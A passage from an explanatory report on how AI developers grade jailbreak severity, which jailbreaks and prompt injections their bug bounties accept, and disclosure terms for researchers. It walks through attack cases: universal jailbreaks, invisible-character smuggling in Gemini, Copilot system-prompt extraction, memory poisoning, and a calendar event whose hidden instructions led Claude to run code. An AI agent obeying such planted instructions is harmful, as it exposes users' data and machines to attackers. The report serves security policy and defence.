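- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
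- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack. A jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores high.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

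Reliability affects the first criterion too. If a jailbroken model lists twenty supposed flaws and only two are real, the attacker needs expertise to identify the real ones, so the capability gain is smaller.

The grader adds the four scores, and the total gives a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding points can produce such a scale if each extra point represents multiplying the danger. For example, if each point tripled the danger, two extra points would make a jailbreak nine times as dangerous, whichever criteria they came from.

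A finding that scores 0 on capability gain is rated CJS-0, and grading ends there. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. The grader can't lower that level but can raise it, for instance if no quick fix exists, if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with other open findings, or if it has already produced something very dangerous, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.

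A jailbreak can become less serious over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would add no capability.

By the same logic, a jailbreak can be universal and still score CJS-0. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) gives the example of "Do Anything Now", text that users of the first ChatGPT could add to almost any request to get an answer. It was public and easy to use, but that model could give a skilled hacker very little help.

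A developer's scores therefore depend partly on its competitors. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. If a model that is cheap to break became as good at hacking as Fable 5, a jailbreak of Fable 5 would get a lower score, even though the public would be in more danger. Scoring this way is reasonable if the score is meant to help Anthropic decide what to fix first, but it makes the score a poor measure of overall risk.

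### Two illustrative scores

The following findings are hypothetical, and their scores are illustrative. Anthropic has its own tables of points and cut-offs, but for simplicity every criterion here runs from 0 to 4, and totals of up to 4, 8, 12 and 16 correspond to CJS-1, 2, 3 and 4.

In the first case, someone finds a wording that gets a guarded model to point out a flaw in some code, which it would normally refuse to do. The grader scores capability gain first, by giving the same code to several weaker public models. They find the flaw too, so capability gain is 0 and the finding is rated CJS-0, even though the trick works every time and thousands of people have seen it.

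In the second case, a tester writes a single prompt that makes the best hacking model on the market build exploits, write malware and evade security software, all on the first try. Capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization each score 4. Discoverability scores 0 because the tester has told only the developer, but it would rise to 4 if the prompt leaked.

| Criterion | Narrow bypass | Universal jailbreak, private | Universal jailbreak, leaked |
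|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Breadth | – | 4 | 4 |
| Ease of weaponization | – | 4 | 4 |
| Discoverability | – | 0 | 4 |
| Total | – | 12 | 16 |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-3 | CJS-4 |

The narrow bypass shows how much a severity rating can depend on one judgement. If the grader had decided that the guarded model explained the flaw slightly better than its rivals did, and scored the capability gain as 1, the other criteria would have counted too. With 0 for breadth and 4 each for ease and discoverability, the total would have been 9, raising the finding from CJS-0 to CJS-3. With other cut-offs, the rating would still have risen, but by less.

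The zero for discoverability in the second case is also questionable. AISI often needed only hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6, and it kept the methods confidential. Under Anthropic's wording, such a jailbreak could score 0 because a trusted reporter is keeping it quiet, or close to full marks because it is easy to find. A 0 would be misleading, since another skilled team might find a similar one within hours.

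### What a score leads to

Anthropic wants to use the levels to decide how fast it reacts. In its June announcement, it promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class of jailbreak as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. It made no specific promise and set no deadlines for less severe jailbreaks. It also said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

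The four criteria don't include whether anyone is using a jailbreak, although that is the most alarming part of Anthropic's example. A grader would have to account for it by raising the level afterwards.

Amazon's report would probably have been rated low urgency under the framework. If Anthropic was right that eight other models could write the same exploit demonstration, that finding showed no capability gain and would be rated CJS-0.

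### How far the comparison with software flaws goes

Anthropic cites the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) as an example of a standard that AI lacks. CVSS rates software flaws from 0 to 10, so that vendors, security teams and regulators can discuss them in the same terms. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* supports the idea but warns against relying too much on the score. US federal agencies used CVSS scores for years to decide how soon to fix flaws. The government's cybersecurity agency has replaced that rule with a decision procedure, because a CVSS score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether the affected machine is exposed.

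Resilient Cyber expects jailbreak scores to have a similar gap. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is a much smaller problem than the same jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems. This objection matters most to businesses that build on a model. Anthropic mainly worries about people who misuse the public product to attack somebody else, and in those cases it doesn't matter how the victim uses AI.

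A single score is also less stable for a jailbreak than for a software flaw, because a software exploit usually does the same thing each time, while a jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Anthropic handles this by giving a lower ease score to techniques that need skilled prompting and many retries. But retries take little effort if a program makes them. A prompt that works 5 per cent of the time has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 60 independent attempts, unless the developer bans the account first.

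A jailbreak can also work on models from several companies. In CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a guest describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open models and that then worked on leading ones. Companies whose models share a jailbreak have no common code to correct, whereas companies affected by Log4Shell could all install a corrected version of the same software. The same technique may also be CJS-0 on one model and CJS-4 on another. Anthropic's breadth criterion is based on tasks and targets, not models. An earlier scoring system from 0din.ai, described in *Jailbreak Evaluation*, has a technique's "Model Impact Radius" as its first dimension.

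Repairs complicate the grading as well. If a reworded jailbreak gets past a patch, the grader must decide whether it is the old finding or a new one. Resilient Cyber cites a 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. But the proof doesn't show how hard the remaining prompts are to find, which is what matters for severity. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

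### The reporting channel for Fable 5

Along with the framework, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme where outsiders can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Under the terms Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Researchers may publish their findings after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and they are free to warn other developers whose models have the same weakness.

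These terms suit jailbreaks that work on several models, since a researcher can alert all the affected companies at once. They also give the researcher some leverage over the severity grade, because Anthropic would find it awkward to rate a jailbreak as minor if the researcher could later publish an account showing it was serious.

The lack of payment is a weakness because, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave note, Anthropic itself has argued that some people may sell jailbreaks to criminals if there are no well-paid ways to report them. The channel is also narrow. Anthropic's paid programme for biological, chemical and nuclear jailbreaks has much stricter confidentiality terms, which they think reflects political pressure after the Fable 5 shutdown more than the size of the danger. They may be right about the motive, but there is also a safety reason to be more careful with a working recipe for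 a chemical weapon, since no software update can protect the public from it.

### Developers as their own graders

The main objection to the framework is that the developers who apply it gain from giving a successful attack a low grade, since they like to announce that their models withstood outside attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave speak partly from experience. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to developers as an independent researcher, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests many developers' models before release. They say developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act.

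Even with the rule against lowering a total, a developer can still give low scores on the individual criteria. It has the most discretion over capability gain, because it chooses which rival models to compare and which tasks to give them. Anthropic made this comparison for the Amazon report, then drafted a scale on which the result would probably get the lowest level. The principle behind that scale is sound, but an outsider who reads that Anthropic has no evidence of a critical jailbreak in Fable 5.1 has to trust Anthropic's grading.

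Excluding developers from scoring completely would lose useful knowledge, since they know most about what their models can do without safeguards. Outsiders have interests too. A researcher gets more attention for a critical jailbreak than for a minor one, and an organization like FAR.AI might get more work if independent grading became normal.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose starting with a public rubric detailed enough for an expert in the field to check a grade. Anthropic's draft provides much of this for hacking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would also let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A developer's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the developer would include such decisions in its published statistics. The appeal process seems the most useful of their proposals in the short term, because it leaves routine grading to the developer and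 makes habitual undergrading visible.

In the longer term they want an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company and publish how long each took to fix its models. Their precedent is CERT/CC, which has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. Longpre and Appel had already called for a similar body in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), partly because researchers often tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. In July 2026 university researchers released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI flaws to CERT/CC, but its usefulness depends on whether developers respond.

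Resilient Cyber would prefer to hand the scoring standard to an existing industry body, ideally OWASP, a software-security organization that is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The author helped found that project and admits bias. Handing over the standard would make it harder for developers to write rules that favour them, but somebody would still have to grade each jailbreak.

### Who has adopted it

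By December 2026, Anthropic was the only developer known to use the CJS scale publicly. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had helped with the draft, but that did not commit them to grading their own models by it. OpenAI said in September that it was working with industry partners on a common rating system, but did not name Anthropic's.

The two efforts may be merging. On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed its own CVSS-style system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four criteria. The Forum is an industry-backed non-profit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its proposal is therefore more likely to become the standard than one from Anthropic, though it doesn't oblige any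 member to publish its grades.

Neither SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, nor the Chinese developer of Kimi is a member. The US government hasn't committed to a scale either.

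## Bug bounties that exclude jailbreaks

A severity scale helps only if the developer accepts the report. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) pay outsiders who find security flaws in their products, but their standing public bounties exclude ordinary jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic also run private bounties for a few kinds of universal jailbreak. Researchers must pass a selection process to take part and promise to keep their findings secret.

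### What the companies pay for

The largest payments are for conventional security flaws. In November 2026 OpenAI raised the top payment in its security bounty to $172,000, for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Its newer safety bounty pays up to $7,500 (SecurityWeek). The highest standard reward in Google's AI programme is $20,000 (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*), though bonuses can raise a payment to a maximum of $30,000 (OODA Loop, *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*). Microsoft offered $4,000 to $30,000 for flaws in its Copilot assistant in rules dated November 2024, and xAI offered $250 to $20,000 in a notice from early 2026. Meta limits its bounty to privacy and security issues (Future of Life Institute, 2025, *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model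 Vulnerabilities*).

| Bounty | Pays for | Excludes | Where excluded reports go | Proof required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, AI products | Changes to a victim's account or data, leaks of private data, theft of model parameters | Jailbreaks and other content problems | Feedback buttons inside the product | A realistic attack that could cause significant harm |
| OpenAI, security | Security flaws, such as access beyond a user's permissions | Model-safety problems | The safety bounty, if they qualify | Must meet OpenAI's criteria for a security vulnerability |
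| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, ways around account bans | Jailbreaks and general content-policy bypasses | Private campaigns, for accepted applicants | Consistent reproduction, material harm and a suggested fix |
| OpenAI, biology (private) | Universal jailbreaks for biological questions | Other harms | OpenAI's other bounties | One prompt that gets answers to every set question |
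| Anthropic, public | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | An email address for model safety | Reproducible steps and a working demonstration |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Serious flaws that affect customers' security | Attacks that affect only the attacker; offensive or wrong answers | A separate form for offensive answers | Reproducible steps on the latest version |
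| Meta | Privacy and security flaws, such as extraction of training data | Jailbreaks and other content problems | No dedicated route | Consistent reproduction |
| SpaceXAI | Security flaws that affect users or employees | Jailbreaks and prompt injection | An email address for safety | Reproducible steps and a demonstrated security impact |

Some of these boundaries produce odd results. OpenAI (2026) pays for ways to evade account bans, which makes sense because it relies on bans to stop people who get past its other safeguards. But a stranger who found a universal hacking jailbreak like the ones AISI found in GPT-5.6 would qualify for neither the safety bounty nor the biology bounty, unless OpenAI made an exception. (It considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix.)

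In 2025, Anthropic began accepting reports of universal biological jailbreaks that people had seen on social media or forums. It also has invitation-only bounties and an unpaid channel for Fable 5.

### Prompt injection and the victim test

Most of the companies treat prompt injection more generously than jailbreaks if it harms someone other than the attacker. In its 2023 criteria, Google accepted injections that are invisible to the victim and change the victim's account or property. OODA Loop gives two examples from Google's 2025 programme: a hidden instruction that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that summarizes a person's email and sends the summary to the attacker. SecurityWeek reported that the 2025 programme excludes prompt injection altogether, which seems too broad, since both examples are prompt injections.

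Microsoft excludes prompt injections that affect only the attacker or produce content that only the attacker sees. OpenAI pays when an outsider's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive data, but the attack has to work at least half the time. In its notice, xAI directed reports of both prompt injection and jailbreaks to its safety address. Anthropic's public bounty doesn't name prompt injection, so researchers have to guess whether an attack counts as a flaw in the code or a problem with the model's responses.

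OpenAI's 50 per cent rule makes reports easy to check. If an injection works half the time, an engineer who tries it four times has a 94 per cent chance of seeing it work at least once. For an injection that works 10 per cent of the time, the engineer would need 22 attempts to have a 90 per cent chance. But the less reliable injection can still do a lot of damage. An attacker who hid it in emails to 1,000 people with vulnerable agents would hijack about 100 of those agents.

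Asking whether there is a victim is sensible for sorting prompt injections, because a user who tricks an assistant into reading out the user's own email has harmed nobody. It works badly for the most serious jailbreaks. Google's criteria correctly describe a jailbreak as something a person does "in your own session", but if that session produces instructions for a nerve agent, the victims may be people who have never used a Google product.

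### How the exclusions changed

Google had already excluded jailbreaks in October 2023, when it published criteria for reports about its AI products. It also excluded harmful answers that anyone could find online, and harmful tasks that people could already do with other tools. A March 2025 copy of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* used the same wording on jailbreaks. At that time, Google paid $100 to $13,337 for abuse-related flaws, depending on how likely an attack was and how much harm it could do.

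In October 2025 Google moved AI flaws into a separate bug bounty programme with larger rewards. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, presented the change mainly as a clarification of the rules. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* noted that Google excluded jailbreaks but asked people to keep reporting them through the product.

Kotsovinos and Flynn wrote that Google had by then paid more than $430,000 for AI-related flaws. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that an invitation-only hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025 led to more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. If Google's total includes this event, very little of the money was paid through the open programme.

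OpenAI made a bigger change in March 2026, when it launched its safety bounty. Until then, its public bounties did not clearly cover cases where an outsider showed that an OpenAI agent could be dangerous without breaking any conventional security rule. The new programme covers these cases but still excludes jailbreaks.

Anthropic mostly changed its wording. Until May 2026, it had a separate disclosure policy that excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" but invited people to email jailbreaks anyway (Anthropic, 2026). It then moved vulnerability reports to its public bounty, which excludes jailbreaks by name and gives the same email address for them. Between 2023 and 2026, the companies became willing to pay for reports of more kinds of harm that agents can do to their users, but they didn't open their public bounties to jailbreaks.

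### The companies' reasons

Bug bounties for ordinary software work because a report usually leads to a repair. OpenAI has argued that problems with a model's behaviour are different because "they are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Google likewise expects to correct harmful content through long-term safety training of the whole model. If an individual report leads to no specific change, it is unclear what the company would be paying for. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes OpenAI's rule that it "cannot reward requests for general product improvements".

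Paying for jailbreaks could also bring in too many reports. FAR.AI broke Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. If Google paid $5,000 for every new jailbreak, someone with an automated search could sell Google one after another at a large profit, and Google might end up little better protected. Bounty programmes are struggling with volume even without jailbreaks. SecurityWeek reported that the Internet Bug Bounty had stopped taking new reports because it was receiving so many AI-assisted submissions.

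Jailbreak reports also take effort to check. A model may give a harmful answer once and refuse the next ten times, and it may take a biologist to tell that a frightening answer about a pathogen is nonsense. Google prefers its feedback buttons partly because they automatically record the model version and the user's context, which its safety staff need to work out what went wrong.

For most jailbreaks, such as a new way to get a rude joke out of a chatbot, these reasons are convincing.

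### The replies

Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute the claim that repairs must take a long time, since some defences can learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Other cases support their view. OpenAI patched all seven universal attacks that AISI reported before ChatGPT agent's launch, and within weeks Anthropic trained a classifier against the technique in the Amazon report.

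AISI later found a universal jailbreak in every round against GPT-5.6, no matter how many OpenAI had fixed, which shows the limit of this reply. A report can therefore lead to a useful fix without bringing the developer noticeably closer to having no jailbreaks left. But companies already accept this with ordinary software, and have paid for reports of web browser flaws for many years without expecting to find them all.

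A simpler way to avoid endless reports is to pay only for universal jailbreaks in the most dangerous fields. Anthropic's 2024 contest paid for partial successes too, yet received only 113 reports in two months. An open programme would get more, including many worthless ones, but requiring detailed answers to several set questions would automatically rule out most of those.

Bounty programs can still collect the technical details that Google wants. Microsoft asks people who report a Copilot flaw to include the conversation's identification code, which they can get by typing a short command. Google could do something similar. Its feedback buttons are a poor way to report a serious jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that users can mark a response as unsafe but can't describe the method behind it, get no acknowledgement and can't follow what happens next. Google's form for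 reporting illegal content comes with a warning that Google may take no action.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that companies may prefer not to receive jailbreak reports, because a written record of a known danger could help someone who later sues the developer for negligence. They cite legal scholars who made this point in 2024, and note that in April 2026 OpenAI supported a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, before backing away from it. The incentive is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence that it shaped any company's bounty. It also doesn't fit well with Anthropic and SpaceXAI publishing email addresses for reports, since an emailed report creates a record too.

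### How common the exclusions are

The best evidence about the wider industry comes from *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025). The three University of Edinburgh researchers drew 264 companies from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products. They searched for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines, then sorted the passages about AI by theme. Two of them independently labelled a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely. For companies whose policies mentioned AI, they also used archived pages to trace changes from 2018 to August 2025.

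They found that 36 per cent of the companies had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 18 per cent, or 48 companies, mentioned AI-specific risks. Among companies that build their own models, about half mentioned AI flaws or listed AI products, and only 8 per cent had no channel.

Among policies that took a position, the results varied widely by type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
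|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Theft of a model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The researchers report a 27 per cent acceptance rate for jailbreaking, but this covers only the eleven policies that address it. Most companies' policies didn't mention jailbreaking, and some of those companies may accept a jailbreak report under their general rules. Cursor, for example, has patched a prompt injection flaw although its policy doesn't mention AI.

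Piao and colleagues also counted the reasons companies gave for excluding AI flaws. The most common was a lack of demonstrable impact (eight instances), followed by the view that the behaviour was normal for a language model (seven), reproducibility (five) and low risk (four). Inability to patch the problem, which is OpenAI's best-known argument, came up only twice, although the small companies in the sample may not have thought about it as much as OpenAI has.

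The exclusions cover the kinds of harm that the public hears about most. Toxic content and false information made up 47 per cent of the 320 recorded incidents involving the companies that the researchers studied. Model theft and attacks with deliberately distorted inputs, which several large companies pay people to report, made up less than 10 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that the incident database relies heavily on news reports, so it probably overstates how common embarrassing chatbot answers are and misses flaws that companies fix quietly.

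Piao and colleagues see two sides to whether a jailbreak is a flaw at all. A spell-checker will improve the grammar of an abusive letter, and nobody could claim a bounty for that. But they find it worrying that AI companies sell products that, by the companies' own account, nobody can directly fix. The spell-checker comparison is fair for abusive letters but much weaker for a model that can explain how to grow a dangerous virus, because the developer itself has decided that the model needs safeguards against doing so.

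### Bounties that invite universal jailbreaks

OpenAI has asked for the jailbreaks that its public bounties exclude, but only in biology and chemistry and only from people it has approved. In its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that would get ChatGPT agent to answer ten dangerous questions from a new chat. It offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered using several prompts. Applicants had to describe their experience and submit a 150-word plan.

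The terms changed over the next year. For GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) required that the winning prompt not trigger moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the challenge to five questions. On 9 July 2026, the day it released GPT-5.6, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the bounty an ongoing programme with rolling applications.

The moderation condition makes the challenge more realistic in one way, since a real attacker who sets off alarms may lose the account. But it also excludes a jailbreak that gets all the answers and triggers a flag at the end. Someone with a throwaway account could still use that jailbreak, so OpenAI would do well to pay for it too. (It may do so under its discretion to reward partial successes.)

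Organizations have good reasons to choose the participants. A successful entry in biology may contain information that could help someone make a weapon, and entrants can see on the platform whether their attacks are working. Anthropic said its May 2025 round was invitation-only because limiting numbers let it give each participant timely feedback. But vetting isn't always essential. Anthropic let anyone attack its chemical-weapons safeguards in the public demo of February 2025.

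### What participants may say

Vetted researchers must also sign a confidentiality agreement, which has caused more argument than the vetting. OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's terms for its biological and chemical programme, as quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, require participants to get express consent before disclosing jailbreaks outside the programme, "even resolved ones".

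The case for secrecy is strongest for the prompts and answers. A universal jailbreak is easy to copy. Even after a developer patches its model against one, the jailbreak may work again with small changes, and it may still work on a competitor's unpatched model. If a participant posts it online, the developer can't undo the damage.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that this risk is serious but argue that the agreements go much further than it requires. In conventional software security, a researcher typically kept quiet for a few months while the company fixed the flaw, and could still warn other affected companies privately. The AI bounties require participants to stay quiet indefinitely, and it isn't clear whether they may tell a second developer that the same jailbreak works on its model. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked them why anyone would sign such an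 agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", especially when the organization might not pay.

Her last point applies to the early OpenAI bounties, which reserved the $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak. Somebody who found the second might get a smaller award or nothing, and would still have to keep quiet. Many commenters on the forum Hacker News objected to the GPT-5.5 bounty on similar grounds, complaining that participants had no recourse if OpenAI rejected a submission. One commenter with relevant interests said that signing was "a lot to ask". These comments are weak evidence about how many skilled people stayed away, but they show that the terms put off at least some.

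Anthropic has looser disclosure rules for ordinary software flaws. In its public bounty, it supports researchers' right to publish and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. But it asks them to wait for its written confirmation before telling anyone about the flaw in its own product, and it sets no deadline for giving that confirmation.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping full prompts and harmful answers secret while letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed waiting period. Researchers could also inform governments and any other developer whose model has the same weakness. This seems better than the present arrangement, in which outsiders can learn about a jailbreak and its repair only if the developer chooses to publish that information. A sentence such as "we found a universal jailbreak in March and the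 company fixed it in June" would help nobody build a weapon, and OpenAI and AISI have already shown that a public summary can leave out the method.

### Legal protection for researchers

Researchers outside the private bounties usually break the developer's terms of use when they look for jailbreaks, because they have to ask a model for forbidden content. Many security programmes include a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbors in 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI and 18 per cent of the others, and they recommend that more companies add them.

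A safe harbor may not help with jailbreaks if the same policy excludes them. Anthropic promises not to pursue researchers who look for vulnerabilities "in accordance with this Policy", and reserves the right to decide who qualifies. It then puts jailbreaks out of scope and asks people to report them by email, so a researcher can't be sure that the promise covers the testing that led to the report. Anthropic could settle this by adding a sentence to the policy, without paying for jailbreaks. A full solution would also have to deal with account bans, since legitimate testing looks much like an attack to an automated monitor.

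SpaceXAI offers outsiders little reassurance. In its early 2026 notice, xAI capped the damages a bounty participant could recover from it at $200. On its *Trust & Safety* page, the company promises to take every safety report seriously, but Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply when he sent it a universal jailbreak.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

The independent clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want for grading jailbreaks could also take over some of this work. It would check submitters' identities and notify developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would have limited time to fix the jailbreaks, and could share examples through the clearinghouse to train their classifiers. They would jointly fund the rewards, so researchers would no longer depend on one company's willingness to pay.

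Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Harvard, Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon built FLARE-AI to pass reports to CERT/CC. But it can't make a developer respond, and it doesn't pay the person who wrote the report.

The software disclosure model also needs some adjustment. CERT/CC can publish an advisory once a repair is available, and users then protect themselves by installing it. With a biological jailbreak, users have nothing to install, and publishing the method could be dangerous even after a repair. A clearinghouse would have to pressure slow developers by publishing other information, such as how many reports of serious jailbreaks each had received and how long it took to fix them. The clearinghouse would also hold a large collection of working attacks on several companies' models, which would be an attractive target for thieves.

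The companies already have a more limited alternative, an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum to share information about jailbreaks and defences. Outsiders can't tell how much the members use it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish figures on that. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, isn't a member, so a warning sent only to members won't reach it.

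## Prompt injection reports closed as not a vulnerability

AI companies and outside researchers often disagree about which prompt injections harm someone other than the attacker and so count as security flaws. In 2025 and early 2026, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic each turned down reports of successful attacks on their assistants. The companies did not dispute that the attacks worked, but argued that the results were not security vulnerabilities or that users were responsible for preventing them.

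### Two competitions that no agent survived

In March and April 2025 Gray Swan invited the public to attack 22 models working as agents with simulated tools. The sponsors included AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes and made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly, and more capable models were not reliably harder to break.

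Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7 per cent of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1 per cent. Indirect attacks probably work so well because a model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of text. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) points out that nothing in that sequence marks which parts are instructions and which are data.

The organizers turned 4,700 of the best attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models, including some that weren't in the contest. Most of the models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries. The organizers planned to keep the leaderboard private to stop developers from tuning their models to known attacks and criminals from copying them.

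A later contest covered only indirect injection and required attackers to leave no sign of the attack in the agent's final reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 people. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates can't be compared with the 27.1 per cent of 2025, because the later contest counted attempts instead of sessions and also required concealment. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models, and AISI and CAISI received all of them. The organizers published only 95 attacks, which had worked on the open model Qwen but not on any closed model.

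The organizers describe their rates as an upper bound, since participants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But the rates also count every failed draft, whereas a criminal who found wording that worked could send only that version to thousands of people. Successes also kept rising steadily with the number of attempts, so participants apparently weren't running out of ideas.

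### Invisible text in Gemini

In 2025 the security company FireTail tested whether chatbots would read characters that are invisible on screen, and found that Google's Gemini did. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by vict0ni, illustrates the danger with a calendar invitation. The invitation's title looks normal to the user, but hidden characters change what Gemini says about the event.

Google declined to fix a reported prompt injection flaw in Gemini. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google as saying the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning it works by deceiving a person. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) reported that this left users responsible for protecting themselves.

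Google has a point, because the false calendar details do no damage until somebody acts on them, and an attacker could also put a plain lie in an invitation. But a careful person can inspect a plain lie, whereas here the invitation looks harmless and the user hears the false version from an assistant they have reason to trust. Android Authority also warned in its headline that the technique could send private information to a stranger, which would go well beyond social engineering. The calendar example, however, only involves false information.

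The better argument against Google is that a defence was evidently available. ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the same technique, while DeepSeek and Grok did not. A developer can remove most invisible characters before a model reads the text, which is much easier than teaching the model to recognise every malicious instruction. Google's new bounty programme did cover some hidden instructions, but the company objected that this attack had no serious consequence.

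### Four Copilot reports

In early January 2026 the engineer John Russell published four findings about Microsoft Copilot. He had got Copilot to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions its developer gives it, and had got around a limit on file uploads. He had also run commands inside Copilot's sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain whatever runs there. According to the security vendor TecnetOne, Microsoft had dismissed the findings under its official criteria. The blog HackingPassion quotes Microsoft's reason for closing the cases, that they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". Russell replied that he had tried the same methods on Claude and it had refused all of them.

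Microsoft seems to have the stronger argument, at least based on the published descriptions. A user who reads Copilot's instructions or runs a command in a sandbox has not harmed anyone else, unless the instructions contain secrets or the command escapes the sandbox. Claude's refusals show that Anthropic made it stricter, but a company can reasonably let users do harmless things that a competitor blocks.

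Microsoft responded differently when an attack targeted another user. The security company Varonis found that one click on a malicious link could make Copilot send a user's data to an attacker, even after the user had closed the chat. According to BeyondMachines, Varonis reported this attack, called Reprompt, on 31 August 2025, and Microsoft patched the flaw on 13 January 2026, about a week after Russell's complaint. The fix was slow, taking four and a half months, but Microsoft did not dispute that the flaw was a vulnerability.

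Varonis found two more serious Copilot flaws in 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* explains that the latest, CoSnitch, let an attacker use a web page to plant instructions in Copilot's permanent memory of a user. Microsoft fixed that flaw too. The United Nations University (UNU) notes that the underlying problem of distinguishing content from instructions remains.

### A calendar event that ran code

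Anthropic's dispute involved much more serious harm. Claude Desktop Extensions let Claude use other programs on a person's computer. *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, by the security company LayerX, describes asking Claude to check the latest events in Google Calendar and "take care of it". One event contained instructions to download and run some code. Claude passed them to an extension that can run commands, and the code ran with the user's full privileges. LayerX rated the flaw 10 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale.

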